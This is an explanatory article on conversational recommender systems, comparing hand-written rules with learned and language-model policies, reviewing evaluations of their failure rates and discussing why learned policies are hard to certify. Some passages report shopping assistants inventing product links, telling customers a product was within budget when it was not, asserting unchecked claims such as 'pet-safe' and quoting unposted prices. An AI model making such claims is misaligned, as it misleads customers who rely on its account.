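UNICORN clearly beats the rule, especially on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. But the difference between the two Yelp columns is larger than any difference between policies. Researchers had sorted the 590 attributes into 29 topics by hand, which let customers tick several details in one answer. Without that work, EAR did worse than a one-sentence rule. This sorting is knowledge engineering, and here it contributed more than the learning did.

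UNICORN also contains some handwritten logic. Whatever the policy learns, a filter restricts recommendations to items that have every attribute the customer has accepted and that she hasn't already rejected. The filter doesn't exclude items with attributes she has rejected, so if she says she doesn't want red, she may still see a red dress, though the scoring formula lowers its score.

### Learning from recorded conversations

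Both systems leave the wording to templates. In imitation learning, the model learns the wording as well, because it is trained to reproduce what human recommenders said. Most of this research uses ReDial, a corpus of dialogues that Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues collected for *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (2018).

They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paired them up. One person, the seeker, described their taste in films, and the other made suggestions. They asked each pair to exchange about ten messages or more and mention at least four films. Workers tagged each film with an @ sign, and both filled in a form on whether the seeker had seen and liked it. They collected 10,006 conversations with 182,150 messages. Kostric and Balog (2026), in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the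 ReDial Dataset*, count 11,348 conversations when they include the test set.

Each reply by a human recommender becomes one training example, as *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) explains. The input is the conversation up to that point and the target is the reply. Training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log *P*(*wⱼ* | the dialogue so far, *w*₁, …, *wⱼ*₋₁),

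where *wⱼ* is the *j*th word of the human's reply. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words the person used.

This formula doesn't measure whether the seeker liked the suggestion. It also trains the model to talk as if it had a person's past. In one sample that Li and colleagues print, a generic dialogue model says it hasn't seen a film, then asks someone who wanted something clean and family-friendly whether they have seen *The Last House on the Left*, a horror film.

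Li and colleagues thought that 10,000 dialogues were too few to train one large network from scratch, so they built their own system, later known as DeepCRS, from parts that could learn from other data too. One network encodes each message as a list of numbers, and another reads these lists in order to represent the whole conversation. For every film that comes up, a further network predicts whether the seeker liked it. These predictions go into an autoencoder, here a network that fills in the ratings a person hasn't given, which had already learned from the large MovieLens collection of film ratings. Finally, a decoder writes the reply one word at a time and can insert a recommended film instead of a word. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Knowledge-Based Recommender Dialog System*, write this switch as

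*P*(*w*) = *p* · *P*_dialogue(*w*) + (1 − *p*) · *P*_recommender(*w*).

After "have you seen", *p* might fall to 0.1. If the recommender gives *Halloween* a probability of 30%, the film then has a 27% chance of coming next.

DeepCRS bases its recommendations only on films that someone has mentioned, so a statement like "I like science fiction" does not affect them. Chen and colleagues designed KBRD to fix this. It links words in the conversation to entries in DBpedia, a public database that connects films to their actors, directors and genres. A graph network then blends the numbers representing each entry with those of its neighbours, so that related entries have similar numbers. KBRD weights the entries the seeker has mentioned, combines them into a profile and scores every film against it. The profile also changes the probabilities of ordinary words in the reply, so mentioning horror films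 makes words like "scary" more likely.

KBRD's recommender gives everything in DBpedia that isn't a film a score of minus infinity, so it never picks an actor or a genre. This restriction applies only when the switch selects the recommender, and the system still produces free text the rest of the time.

The test of both systems was how often they picked the film that the human recommender had named. KBRD's first choice matched 3.0% of the time and DeepCRS's 2.3%. With ten choices, the figures were 16.3% and 12.9%. The test may understate the quality of the recommendations, since many other films might have pleased the seeker just as well. It can also overstate it. Kostric and Balog re-ran seven systems, including KBRD, and found that nearly half of the reported accuracy came from naming films that had already come up in the conversation. The human recommenders did this too, so a model that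 imitates them scores higher by repeating films. Human judges, who can recognise a sensible reply even when it doesn't match the human recommender's, found fault with many replies from both DeepCRS and KBRD.

Later designs combined more of the tasks in one model. KBRD has separate networks for dialogue and recommendation. UniCRS uses one language model for both but trains it separately for each, while ReFICR and similar systems train a single model on all the tasks together. Kostric and Balog found that improvements often came more from a stronger underlying language model than from the design around it.

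### Language models with prompts, tools and rewards

A current language model can discuss cameras without the shop having to train it. The owner writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as "find out whether the customer needs a waterproof camera, a zoom and a viewfinder, then recommend one camera from this list". The dialogue policy is then the prompt plus how the model responds to it. The system may keep no separate record of the customer's answers, because the model manages the dialogue state implicitly, as *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) puts it.

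According to *Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025), such a model used without further preparation often recommends items that the company doesn't offer or that don't exist, fails to keep to the required format, and makes worse recommendations towards the end of a list. Smaller models, which companies often choose for speed and cost, have more of these problems.

One remedy is to give the model tools, which are other programs it can call. For the snorkeller, the model would write a database query for waterproof cameras, receive four results and ask her about the zoom. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists recommenders, web search and constraint checkers among the tools in use. It attributes much of these systems' success to the structured components the model coordinates, since the model itself is often not a strong ranker.

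The camera query does the job of a filter rule, but the model writes a new one for every customer. If the model omits "waterproof", the database correctly returns all eight cameras and the adviser continues with the wrong list. *CORAL* (2026) describes choosing the right tool, filling in its arguments and recovering from failed calls as persistent problems.

Recent designs give the language model different amounts of control. In the property assistant of *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search*, the model re-ranks homes that an earlier stage has already retrieved. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes two designs that give the model more control. RecMind plans its own steps and looks up facts before recommending, while MACRS uses a planner to coordinate several specialised responders. *ChainRec* (2026) fixes the tools in advance and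 trains a policy to choose among them. The policy learns first from examples of good choices, then from pairs of better and worse ones through direct preference optimisation. Its choice is similar to EAR's, except that its moves are tool calls.

Zhu and colleagues train the model itself, in two stages. In the first stage, a larger model such as GPT-4o suggests films for each conversation in the training data. Software maps these suggestions to similar titles in the catalogue, the larger model rates the results, and a correction adjusts the popularity of the films to match real choices. The smaller model then learns to imitate the finished lists. This replaces human demonstrations, which Zhu and colleagues consider impractical because nobody can remember a large, changing catalogue well enough to rank it.

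The second stage uses rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several lists for the same conversation and scores each one. A film at position *k* adds 1/log₂(*k* + 1) if the user in fact liked it, and nothing if it is unwanted, repeated or absent from the catalogue. GRPO then compares each list's reward *r* with the others in its group,

advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

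and makes lists with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the model writes two lists of two films. The first has a film the user liked followed by an invented title, and the second has two real films the user didn't want. The lists score 1 and 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO applies the +1 to the whole first list, which makes the invented title more likely along with the good film. Zhu and colleagues' version, Rank-GRPO, compares the lists position by position. Both second-place titles score 0, so Rank-GRPO neither rewards nor penalises the invented one. This score treats a film that doesn't exist the same as a real one the user dislikes, so a designer who wants the invented title to count as worse has to add a penalty.

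*Retrieval Augmented Conversational Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* applies rewards at an earlier stage, to the program that picks candidate films for the language model. All such training needs a record of what the user liked, but that record usually contains only a few of the films that would have suited them, a difficulty summed up in the title of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

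### Which work goes and which replaces it

DeepCRS shows how much knowledge engineering can go. Apart from the recorded dialogues, it needs only a list of film titles and a set of ratings, as Manzoor and Jannach (2021) point out in *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning*. Nobody drew a dialogue graph, wrote its replies or decided which films suit which tastes. The work that replaces these tasks is of a different kind:

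| Work in a hand-built adviser | What takes over | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the dialogue graph | A policy trained on rewards | Choosing rewards, designing the state, writing a user simulator |
| Writing reply templates | A model that imitates people | Collecting and labelling conversations |
| Writing filter and ranking rules | A recommender trained on past choices | Cleaning records, grouping attributes, linking items to databases |
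| Revising rules | Retraining, or a new prompt | Testing the whole system again |

The clearest measurement of the saving comes from a neighbouring field, where Amazon's Alexa Conversations toolkit is used to build voice services such as ticket booking. The Atom Tickets service for cinema tickets originally took 5,500 lines of code and nearly 800 training examples, according to Amazon's *Introducing Alexa Conversations (Preview), a New AI-Driven Approach to Natural Dialogs* (2019). AWSInsider's *Amazon Boosts Alexa AI Chops* (2020) reports Amazon's figures for the version built with the toolkit, which took 1,700 lines and 13 sample dialogues.

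That is almost 70% less code, though the figures come from the company selling the method and don't include hours of work. Rebuilding a service is also easier than building it, because the developers already know what it should do. No comparable before-and-after count seems to exist for a conversational recommender.

In *Alexa Conversations* (Acharya, Adhikari and colleagues, 2021), the remaining effort goes into writing about ten sample dialogues, which a simulator expands into about 10,000 by varying the wording and having customers change their minds. For a pizza service, the researchers estimate that seven samples replaced hundreds of dialogue paths. That estimate assumes a developer would otherwise code most paths separately. A web form with fields for size, crust, cheese and toppings would cover the same orders on one page, though it wouldn't understand a correction such as "actually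 make it small".

The developer must still label the sample dialogues in a special markup language and provide the system's replies, examples of what customers might say, and the programs that place the order. In the simulator, both the customer and the system follow handwritten rules. Amazon's engineers wrote those rules once for every developer who uses the toolkit, which saves work but makes each service built this way depend on the engineers' assumptions about how customers behave.

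Recorded conversations can be cheap. Li and colleagues paid each of the two workers in a dialogue 50 cents, so the 10,006 dialogues cost about $10,000 before taxes and trial rounds, and hundreds of studies have since used them. Conversations about films are easy to collect because almost anyone can talk about films. A bank that wanted 10,000 good conversations about pensions would have to record qualified advisers, so it would again be paying for expert knowledge, this time as transcripts.

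Prompting can also take a lot of work, although the owner of the camera shop can write a prompt in an afternoon. *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for making language models reason often depend on extensive manual prompt writing, which is slow and costly and sometimes needs a specialist in the subject. It also describes building a general reward model, a program that could score an agent's behaviour reliably in any field, as a major unsolved problem. Until someone builds one, each project has to decide for itself how heavily to penalise a rejected camera or a tiresome question.

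Learning the dialogue policy doesn't remove ordinary software work either. When Kostric and Balog re-ran their seven systems from published code, three had faults that stopped them from running, and two had default settings that differed from those in the papers.

Maintenance changes the most, because a trained policy has no faulty rule for an expert to find and correct. Instead, the engineer adjusts the rewards or adds examples, then retrains the policy. This may fix the fault but can also change replies that were fine before. Editing a prompt is quicker but carries the same risk.

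## How often learned systems fail when people judge their replies

Researchers usually evaluate a new recommender by comparing it with an older one. The papers on DeepCRS and KBRD, the two film recommenders trained on ReDial conversations, both reported that the new system did better. Neither comparison shows how many of the replies a customer would find acceptable. Manzoor and Jannach counted the acceptable replies in two studies, published together in 2021.

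### Judging each reply on its own

The first study used 70 randomly chosen ReDial dialogues. After each message from the person seeking a film, both systems received the human conversation so far. DeepCRS returned 399 replies and KBRD 359, because KBRD sometimes returned nothing. Two judges per system then marked each reply and each recommendation as meaningful or not in its context. The judges received no definition of "meaningful", but they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

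| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Replies not meaningful | 31% | 42% |
| Recommendations not meaningful | 40% | 45% |
| Dialogues without one meaningful recommendation | 25 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Dialogues free of problems | 5 of 70 | 5 of 70 |

Many of the bad recommendations were easy to agree on. For example, someone who had liked *Avengers: Infinity War* was recommended *The Secret Life of Pets*, an animated comedy.

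The overall figures include greetings, goodbyes and other small talk, where about 86% of the replies made sense. Without the small talk, DeepCRS failed on 38% of its replies and KBRD on 51%.

Because a dialogue contains several replies, a failure rate of one reply in three leaves few dialogues without a failure. DeepCRS averaged 5.7 replies per dialogue. If each reply had a 69% chance of not failing, independently of the others, about 0.69^5.7 = 12% of dialogues would have no failures, or roughly eight of the 70. The judges found five such dialogues. By the same calculation, a recommender that gives six replies per dialogue needs a failure rate below 0.9% per reply to keep 95% of its dialogues free of failures.

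The study has several weaknesses. The judges saw the human recommender's reply next to the system's, and may have marked down replies that suffered by comparison. One of the three judges was also an author of the paper and gave the second opinion on both systems. *End-to-End Learning for Conversational Recommendation* (Jannach and Manzoor, 2020), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that nine of the 70 original conversations were themselves broken, in some cases because a worker had misunderstood the instructions. If none of those nine could have produced a clean dialogue, excluding them raises the share of clean dialogues only from 7% to 8%.

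The test was too easy in one respect, because the researchers went back to the human conversation after each system reply. Neither system had to continue from its own mistakes, as it would have to when a real customer responded to a bad suggestion.

Manzoor and Jannach also checked how much of the text was new. DeepCRS used only 46 different sentences in its 399 replies, and all of them came from the training data, two with the words in a different order. KBRD used 159, of which only five were new and intact. It also produced 11 broken sentences. KBRD's designers had tested its language with automatic measures of fluency and variety, but these mostly measured the English of the crowd workers who had written nearly every sentence.

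### A rival built from if-statements

The second study added a third system, which Manzoor and Jannach wrote as a few dozen if-statements. It uses keywords to decide which of five situations it is in, such as a greeting, a request for a film or a question, and replies with a matching stock phrase. If the seeker has named a genre, it recommends a film from that genre. Otherwise it recommends one similar to the last film the seeker mentioned. It recommends only the most popular 15% of films and never repeats a recommendation within a dialogue. The similarity scores come from a model fitted to film ratings, so the system is partly learned, but people wrote its entire dialogue policy.

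Manzoor and Jannach drew 70 fresh dialogues from ReDial and recruited 137 people, most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read ten dialogue fragments and scored all three systems' replies from 1 ("entirely meaningless") to 5 ("perfectly meaningful"). One fragment contained a deliberately senseless reply as an attention check, and 68 people failed it. Manzoor and Jannach excluded them and 11 others whose scores looked suspicious, such as very different scores for nearly identical replies. That left 58 participants and 522 rated situations.

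On a five-point scale, DeepCRS averaged 3.07, KBRD 3.52 and the rule-based system 3.77. The difference between KBRD and the rule-based system is small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.002). About one in five of the rule-based system's replies still scored below 3.

The *p*-value is about what a standard test gives if it treats all 522 ratings of each system as independent, but they weren't, because each participant supplied nine of them. *INFACT*, Manzoor and Jannach's later description of their method, advises researchers to check for this kind of dependence. But the same people rated all three systems on the same fragments, which should make a real difference easier to detect. Excluding 58% of participants is a more obvious worry, although ratings from people who give high marks to nonsense would mostly have added noise.

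The rules also had an advantage because Manzoor and Jannach wrote them for the kind of dialogue they saw in ReDial and then tested them on ReDial. They expect the system to do badly in other fields, and perhaps even on other film conversations, and they don't propose it as a way to build recommenders. Still, the result shows that a little handwritten knowledge was enough to match two systems from leading conferences.

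A person who rates one reply at a time can easily miss a repetition, so two judges also went through the dialogues looking for specific faults:

| Fault | DeepCRS | KBRD | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated recommendation | 19 | 32 | None, by design |
| Broken reply | 0 | 17 | None |
| No reply | 0 | 7 | None, by design |
| Question not properly answered | 18 | 13 | 15 |

A short rule was enough to prevent repeated recommendations. Answering questions was harder, and the rule-based system had no clear advantage at it. When a seeker asked what a film was about, the system might reply that it hadn't seen the film yet.

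### Why "better than the previous system" hid the failures

Li and colleagues asked ten people to rank three replies: the human recommender's, DeepCRS's and one from HRED, an older general-purpose dialogue model. DeepCRS generally ranked above HRED, but the rankings don't show how often either model failed. A judge who thought both models' replies were useless still had to rank one above the other. DeepCRS would have ranked higher whether the failure rates were 60% for HRED and 30% for DeepCRS, or 6% and 3%.

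KBRD's designers used an absolute scale from 1 to 3 to measure how well a reply fitted the dialogue. KBRD averaged 1.99 and DeepCRS 1.73. A system would average 1.99 if it scored 2 on 99% of its replies and 1 on the rest, but also if it scored 1 on 50.5% and 3 on the rest, in which case more than half its replies would be bad. The published average omits the distribution of scores, which is needed to distinguish these cases.

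Even the ranking of the two learned systems depends on the test. KBRD beat DeepCRS in the evaluation by KBRD's designers and in Manzoor and Jannach's second study, but it failed more often than DeepCRS in their first study.

### Which of the old faults remain

Most current recommenders build on language models. Researchers tend to test them on lists of recommendations or finished shopping tasks instead of single replies, and often use another language model as the judge. The resulting failure rates therefore aren't directly comparable with the 31% and 42% from 2021.

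Broken and missing replies seem to have largely disappeared. *Shopping Companion* (2026) used a language model to sort 69 failed GPT-5 shopping runs into six kinds of error, none of which is an unreadable or missing reply. Language models also compose their own text instead of using stock sentences, so they can be wrong about anything they mention. DeepCRS had little opportunity to quote a wrong price because it had only 46 sentences.

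Nobody seems to have published a recent rate for repeated recommendations, so it is harder to say how that problem has changed. The closest evidence is from *ShopSimulator* (2026), which reports that Claude 4 Sonnet repeated searches and ignored key attributes in some failed runs. The paper explains this by a weak memory of the state of the task, much like the weakness Manzoor and Jannach suspected in 2021.

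### Recommending items that aren't in the catalogue

A language model that can't see the shop's catalogue has to recall items from its training. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often this goes wrong, using four models in May 2026. Each model received the last 30 items in a person's history and named ten more, for about 300 people per catalogue. The figures are the share of recommended items that the catalogue didn't contain:

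| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

The type of product matters far more than the choice of model. Ravikumar attributes this to the training data, in which famous film titles appear many times and most toy listings hardly ever appear. Some of the missing toys may be real products that aren't in this catalogue, but the shop still couldn't sell them.

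The models' stated confidence is no guide to whether the items they recommend are in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of items in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%.

Counting such items is error-prone. *Se7en* and *Seven (a.k.a. Se7en)* are the same film, so a program that compares titles has to tolerate differences. One common rule accepts a match if every word of a catalogue entry appears in the model's title, so a short entry can match almost any title that contains it. On a sample of the toys, this rule matched 93.8% to the catalogue, a failure rate of 6%, while a human annotator matched 48.9%, a failure rate of 51%. Ravikumar used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge after comparing it with 201 human labels. It misjudged about a fifth of the toys, though its errors in the two directions nearly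 cancelled out. After adjusting for the human labels, Ravikumar estimates the overall failure rate for toys at 51%, with a range from about 42% to 61%.

These rates apply to models working from memory, and even changing the prompt can lower them. When the prompt referred to the catalogue, Llama's rate for local businesses fell from 12.9% to 1.5%. Training also helps. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to recommend, with around 99% of its outputs matching real items. *SRBench* (2026) reports consistently low rates for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, but 7.44% for the smaller Llama 3.2 on beauty products when it was given only a short history.

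All three of these tests used records of past behaviour, with no conversation. The figure is much higher in *RecRM-Bench* (2026), where 33% of labelled outputs contain an invented item or a false detail about a real one. But this dataset is meant to supply training examples for reward models, so it may well contain more failures than ordinary use would produce.

### Ignoring what the customer asked for

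An assistant that searches the web or a product database can recommend a real product and still choose the wrong one. In *ShoppingBench* (2025), missing or mismatched product attributes were the largest cause of GPT-4.1's failures.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 2024 and 2025 with human experts on 145 tasks. In 97 tasks, the customer wants products that meet up to 15 requirements, some of them only implied. For example, a rice cooker "suitable for a family of three to four" should hold about three litres. The other 48 contain a safety trap that the assistant has to notice, such as a plan to use a metal container in a microwave. The models could search the web, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results.

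| | Recommended products on the verified list | Requirements met, on average | Safety traps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 35.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 21.2% | 62.4% | 34.1% |
| Human experts | 38.5% | 68.2% | 77.1% |

The scores are low partly because Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the tested systems could answer, so the table is weak evidence of how the systems handle everyday requests. Even the experts did poorly at finding products on the list. The choice of tasks explains the safety gap less well, because each trap has only one thing to notice and the experts noticed it about twice as often as the best models.

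The results also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements matched those of human judges on 81% of individual product requirements. Replacing it with DeepSeek-v3.2 lowered the share of requirements that GPT-5 was judged to meet from 48.7% to 36.6%, but did not change the ranking of the models. The models in the table are also about a year old, and the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had already brought a large improvement.

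Gemini judged 91.7% of GPT-5.2's reasons valid, compared with 91.0% of the experts', even though the experts' products met more of the requirements. A customer therefore can't assume that a well-argued recommendation is suitable. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes more blatant cases, in which models wrote detailed descriptions of products whose links they had made up, or told customers that a product was within budget when it wasn't. In *Shopping Companion*, 27 of GPT-5's 69 failures involved claims such as "pet-safe" that the model had not confirmed on the product page and had typically guessed from the title.

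OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) defines product accuracy as the percentage of products in a response that meet the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. Search Engine Journal reports that the shopping research tool scored 52% on a set of difficult requests, compared with 37% for ordinary ChatGPT search. By that figure, nearly half of the products it recommended failed to meet a stated requirement. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, and its announcement warns that the tool may get prices and availability wrong.

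### Wrong prices and unwise purchases

Prices are easier to check than suitability. In September 2026, the startup Product.ai published a test of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company put 220 shopping questions to each version five times and collected 8,794 answers. Of the 913 price answers it could check, 85% matched the current listed price, and the median error among the rest was $300.

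The rate of "costly errors" ranged from 14% for paid Perplexity and 17% for paid ChatGPT to 56% for free Gemini, though the newspaper doesn't explain what made an error costly. On 86% of the questions in the same test, the answers repeatedly contradicted one another about some checkable fact. That figure is not an error rate, since many of the answers to such a question may have been right. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it has an interest in finding errors.

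Current assistants tend to answer even when the facts are missing, whereas the 2021 systems often left questions unanswered. BeSeenByAI, a firm that helps companies appear in AI answers, took 136 websites that showed no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what each brand cost. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that 78.5% of the answers still gave a price. Some of these may have been correct, because the assistants could also find prices on review sites. The researchers hand-checked 38 cases in which the assistants seemed to disagree. In ten, an assistant gave a wrong price for the right company, and in six, it gave a price for a different company with the same name. In most of the others, the assistants quoted prices for different plans or billing periods. BeSeenByAI ran the test only once, and it sells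 a remedy for the problem.

Findings about particular assistants go out of date quickly. In November 2024, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon’s Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong* found that product suggestions from Amazon's assistant Rufus were often wrong. Amazon renamed Rufus Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 and says it runs on several language models, including Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova.

Another possible measure is how often customers reject suggestions. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. The rejected products weren't necessarily bad suggestions, since someone who compares three good cameras and buys one has rejected two.

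Customers lose this chance to reject a bad suggestion if the assistant does the buying. In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Walmart's Sparky to buy a carton of milk. All five failed, mainly because of payment problems, and they often misread prices, according to Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗？* (2026). A completed purchase can be worse than a failed one. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, and Claude Opus was the only model that never did.

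## Why a learned policy cannot be certified by inspecting it

Researchers and journalists found these failures by running the systems. A firm would rather rule them out before launch, as the camera shop did by running its rules on all 27 answer sets. Some learned policies allow the same check. The best policy for the camera shop is a table with a row for each of its 27 dialogue states, and the owner can print it, read it and overwrite any row. So learning doesn't by itself make certification impossible. The obstacles are free text and networks that nobody can read row by row.

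### No complete specification and no complete list

Certifying a policy requires a standard for which responses are acceptable. Pieraccini and Huerta describe telephone systems whose designers could specify every response because callers had few options at each step. A customer typing freely about a camera might ask, "Would my dad get on with this one?" A good adviser could say yes and give a reason, ask what he photographs, or suggest something simpler. Jannach and Chen point out that many different replies may be appropriate at the same point in a dialogue. Neither a list of approved replies nor a list of forbidden ones would therefore be complete.

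Software can translate written requirements into formal logic, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that these translations often get the meaning wrong, though their syntax is usually correct. A valid proof based on a mistranslated requirement may therefore fail to show that the policy meets the original one.

Some requirements are clear enough without translation, such as recommending only catalogue items. Someone then has to show that the requirement holds in every dialogue. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write this task as

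∀*w* ∈ *D*: *R*(*M*(*w*)) = 1,

where *D* is the set of possible inputs, *M* the model and *R* a test that returns 1 when the output has the required property. If *D* contains every text up to a certain length, it grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten tokens. A verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try them all, because the one failure could be in the last message it tries.

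A verifier that can also read the model's parameters might rule out many inputs at once. Agarwal and colleagues work towards this by approximating a language model with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. Their construction covers a one-layer model, while commercial models have dozens of layers.

### Paek's argument about control

Tim Paek of Microsoft Research asked whether companies could actually deploy dialogue policies learned from rewards, in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006).

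Paek begins by doubting that every dialogue has an objective to maximise, which a developer has to state. The rewards are "almost always set by intuition, not data", although the system's behaviour is very sensitive to them. In the camera shop, a slightly higher penalty stopped the system from asking any questions. Developers who accept the default rewards may later be puzzled by what the system does. If a client asks for a particular behaviour, developers may find it easier to write a rule than to work out which reward would produce it.

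The developer also has to decide in advance which facts the dialogue state should contain. Suppose the camera shop discovers after launch that it should have asked about budget. With a hand-built adviser, it would add a page and some filter rules. With a learned one, adding a budget entry with four possible values (three price bands and "unknown") increases the number of states from 27 to 108, and the shop has to retrain the whole policy.

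Paek's main complaint is that developers end up with a policy that in effect "wrests control of the dialogue flow from their hands". If a client reports that the system did something odd after several exchanges, the developer needs to fix that one action. The fix is fairly simple if the policy consists of conditional statements. In a policy trained on rewards, it may mean changing the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities, the discount or the objective itself, and each of these affects other dialogues too.

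Developers could overwrite the action, but the policy would then no longer be optimal for its data. Paek doesn't think this matters much if they only wanted a reasonable first draft. Paek cites speech recognition as evidence of what developers prefer, since companies there mostly used handwritten grammars instead of statistical language models because they could predict the effect of changing a grammar.

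Paek considered reinforcement learning the best hope for automating dialogue management, but thought it was probably not ready for practical deployment. Developers would need evidence that learned policies always outperform their own, in every field, before giving up control.

Part of this argument is about the skills developers had in 2006, and it is dated now that anyone can write a prompt. The point about the difficulty of repairing one action is less dated. If the camera shop changes the rule for customers who want a viewfinder, only the nine answer sets with that answer can be affected, so the other 18 don't need to be checked again. In the restaurant recommender EAR, the same network weights produce the probabilities of all 30 moves in every state, so nobody can list in advance the dialogues that retraining will leave unchanged.

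### Learning within a design that people have approved

In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini (2008) examined what developers of commercial systems could gain from these methods. Vaht, in a seminar presentation of the same title, summarises their answer as giving the developer overall control and automating the details. Software might learn which of several prompts works best, or how to recover from a misunderstanding, while the developer keeps control of the graph of the whole dialogue. The developer can then promise the client that the system has a specified response to everything.

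The French telecoms company Orange put a version of this idea into service in October 2009. *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) describes the telephone system, which tests faulty landlines and books technicians' visits. Its designers drew a dialogue graph with alternatives at certain points. The system could offer a time slot or ask the caller to suggest one, and it could refer to itself as "I", as "we" or not at all. A learning program chose among these alternatives. It received 30 points for a booking and 10 for a transfer to a human operator, and lost a point whenever the system failed to hear or understand the caller.

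Bookings rose from 51% of calls to 70% and transfers fell from around 36% to 20%, so calls that ended in neither fell only from about 13% to 10%. The 51% baseline comes from random choices, so the trial doesn't show whether the learned policy did better than the designers' preferred policy.

People had approved every path a caller could take, so the specification remained complete. Developers could see which alternative had performed best and write it permanently into the graph as an ordinary rule that anyone could read. But a program limited in this way can find only the best of the options its designers thought of.

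A later article from Orange, *From research to industry*, describes commercial successes of this kind as very rare. Developers still preferred a simple system that they could read and maintain, even though learned ones had been shown to halve the number of failed dialogues. Their preference is not evidence that simple systems were better for callers, who had to put up with the extra failures. Companies have since given shoppers language models to use on a large scale, so many of them, at least in retail, now accept the loss of control.

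### How errors combine

Suppose a recommender handles each turn in four stages. It interprets the message, chooses a move, selects an item and words the reply. If each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of turns. Only 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29% of six-turn conversations have no errors.

Errors are rarely independent. Most may occur with a few customers, such as those with unusual accents, which leaves more dialogues free of errors but concentrates the failures on those people. Even if nothing is known about how errors coincide, adding up the failure rates shows that a dialogue with 24 stages, each failing at most a share *q* of the time, is free of errors with a probability of at least 1 − 24*q*.

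| Each stage right | One turn right, if independent | Six turns right, if independent | Six turns right, without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 29% | At least 0% |
| 99% | 96% | 79% | At least 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.6% | At least 97.6% |

Separate certificates for the four stages would guarantee nothing about a whole dialogue at 95% per stage, but at 99.9% they would guarantee a good deal, and assuming independence would make little difference.

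But these figures have to hold under the conditions that the other stages create. A policy that chooses well from accurate records may choose badly when the records have been misread. When Orange's service asked callers to propose a time, they hesitated and had side conversations, and speech recognition got worse. The recogniser's error rate therefore depended partly on the dialogue policy, which a separate test of the recogniser would have missed. An end-to-end system has no separate stages to test.

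### Customers adapt and models change

A policy also influences which situations it will face. In the notation of decision processes, with *π*(*a* | *s*) as the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, the probability of a particular dialogue from a given starting state is

∏ *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) *P*(*sₜ*₊₁ | *sₜ*, *aₜ*).

If the shop changes the policy *π*, some dialogues become more common and others rarer, even if customers react to each question as before. A failure rate measured under the old policy may therefore not hold under the new one.

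Customers' reactions, represented by *P*, change too. Putois and colleagues observe that users adapt very quickly to new situations. Regular customers of the camera shop might learn that typing "just show me something" skips the questions. A proof that covers every possible input would still hold, but a statistical guarantee based on last month's customers might not.

The system itself can also change. Each of Orange's servers learned separately. The average score rose until day 20 of the first month, then dropped noticeably because new servers had joined and had to learn from scratch. In the second month, the new servers settled on the same policy as the others. Until then, the policy a caller got depended on which server answered, and good results from the old servers were no evidence about the new ones. Because of the approved graph, the worst a new server could do was choose poorly among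 acceptable alternatives.

Retraining or replacing a language model has no such limit. If the old model failed in at most a share *f* of dialogues, and the new one behaves differently in at most a share *d*, the new failure rate is at most *f* + *d*. For example, if *f* is 1% and *d* is 2%, the new model fails in at most 3% of dialogues.

The shop would have to measure *d* with fresh tests, though, and two language models rarely word a reply identically, so *d* could be close to 100%. Comparing only the cameras they recommend would probably give a much smaller *d*, but the resulting bound would cover only the choice of camera, and the new model might still invent a diving depth. A shop that rents its model may also have little say over when the provider replaces it.

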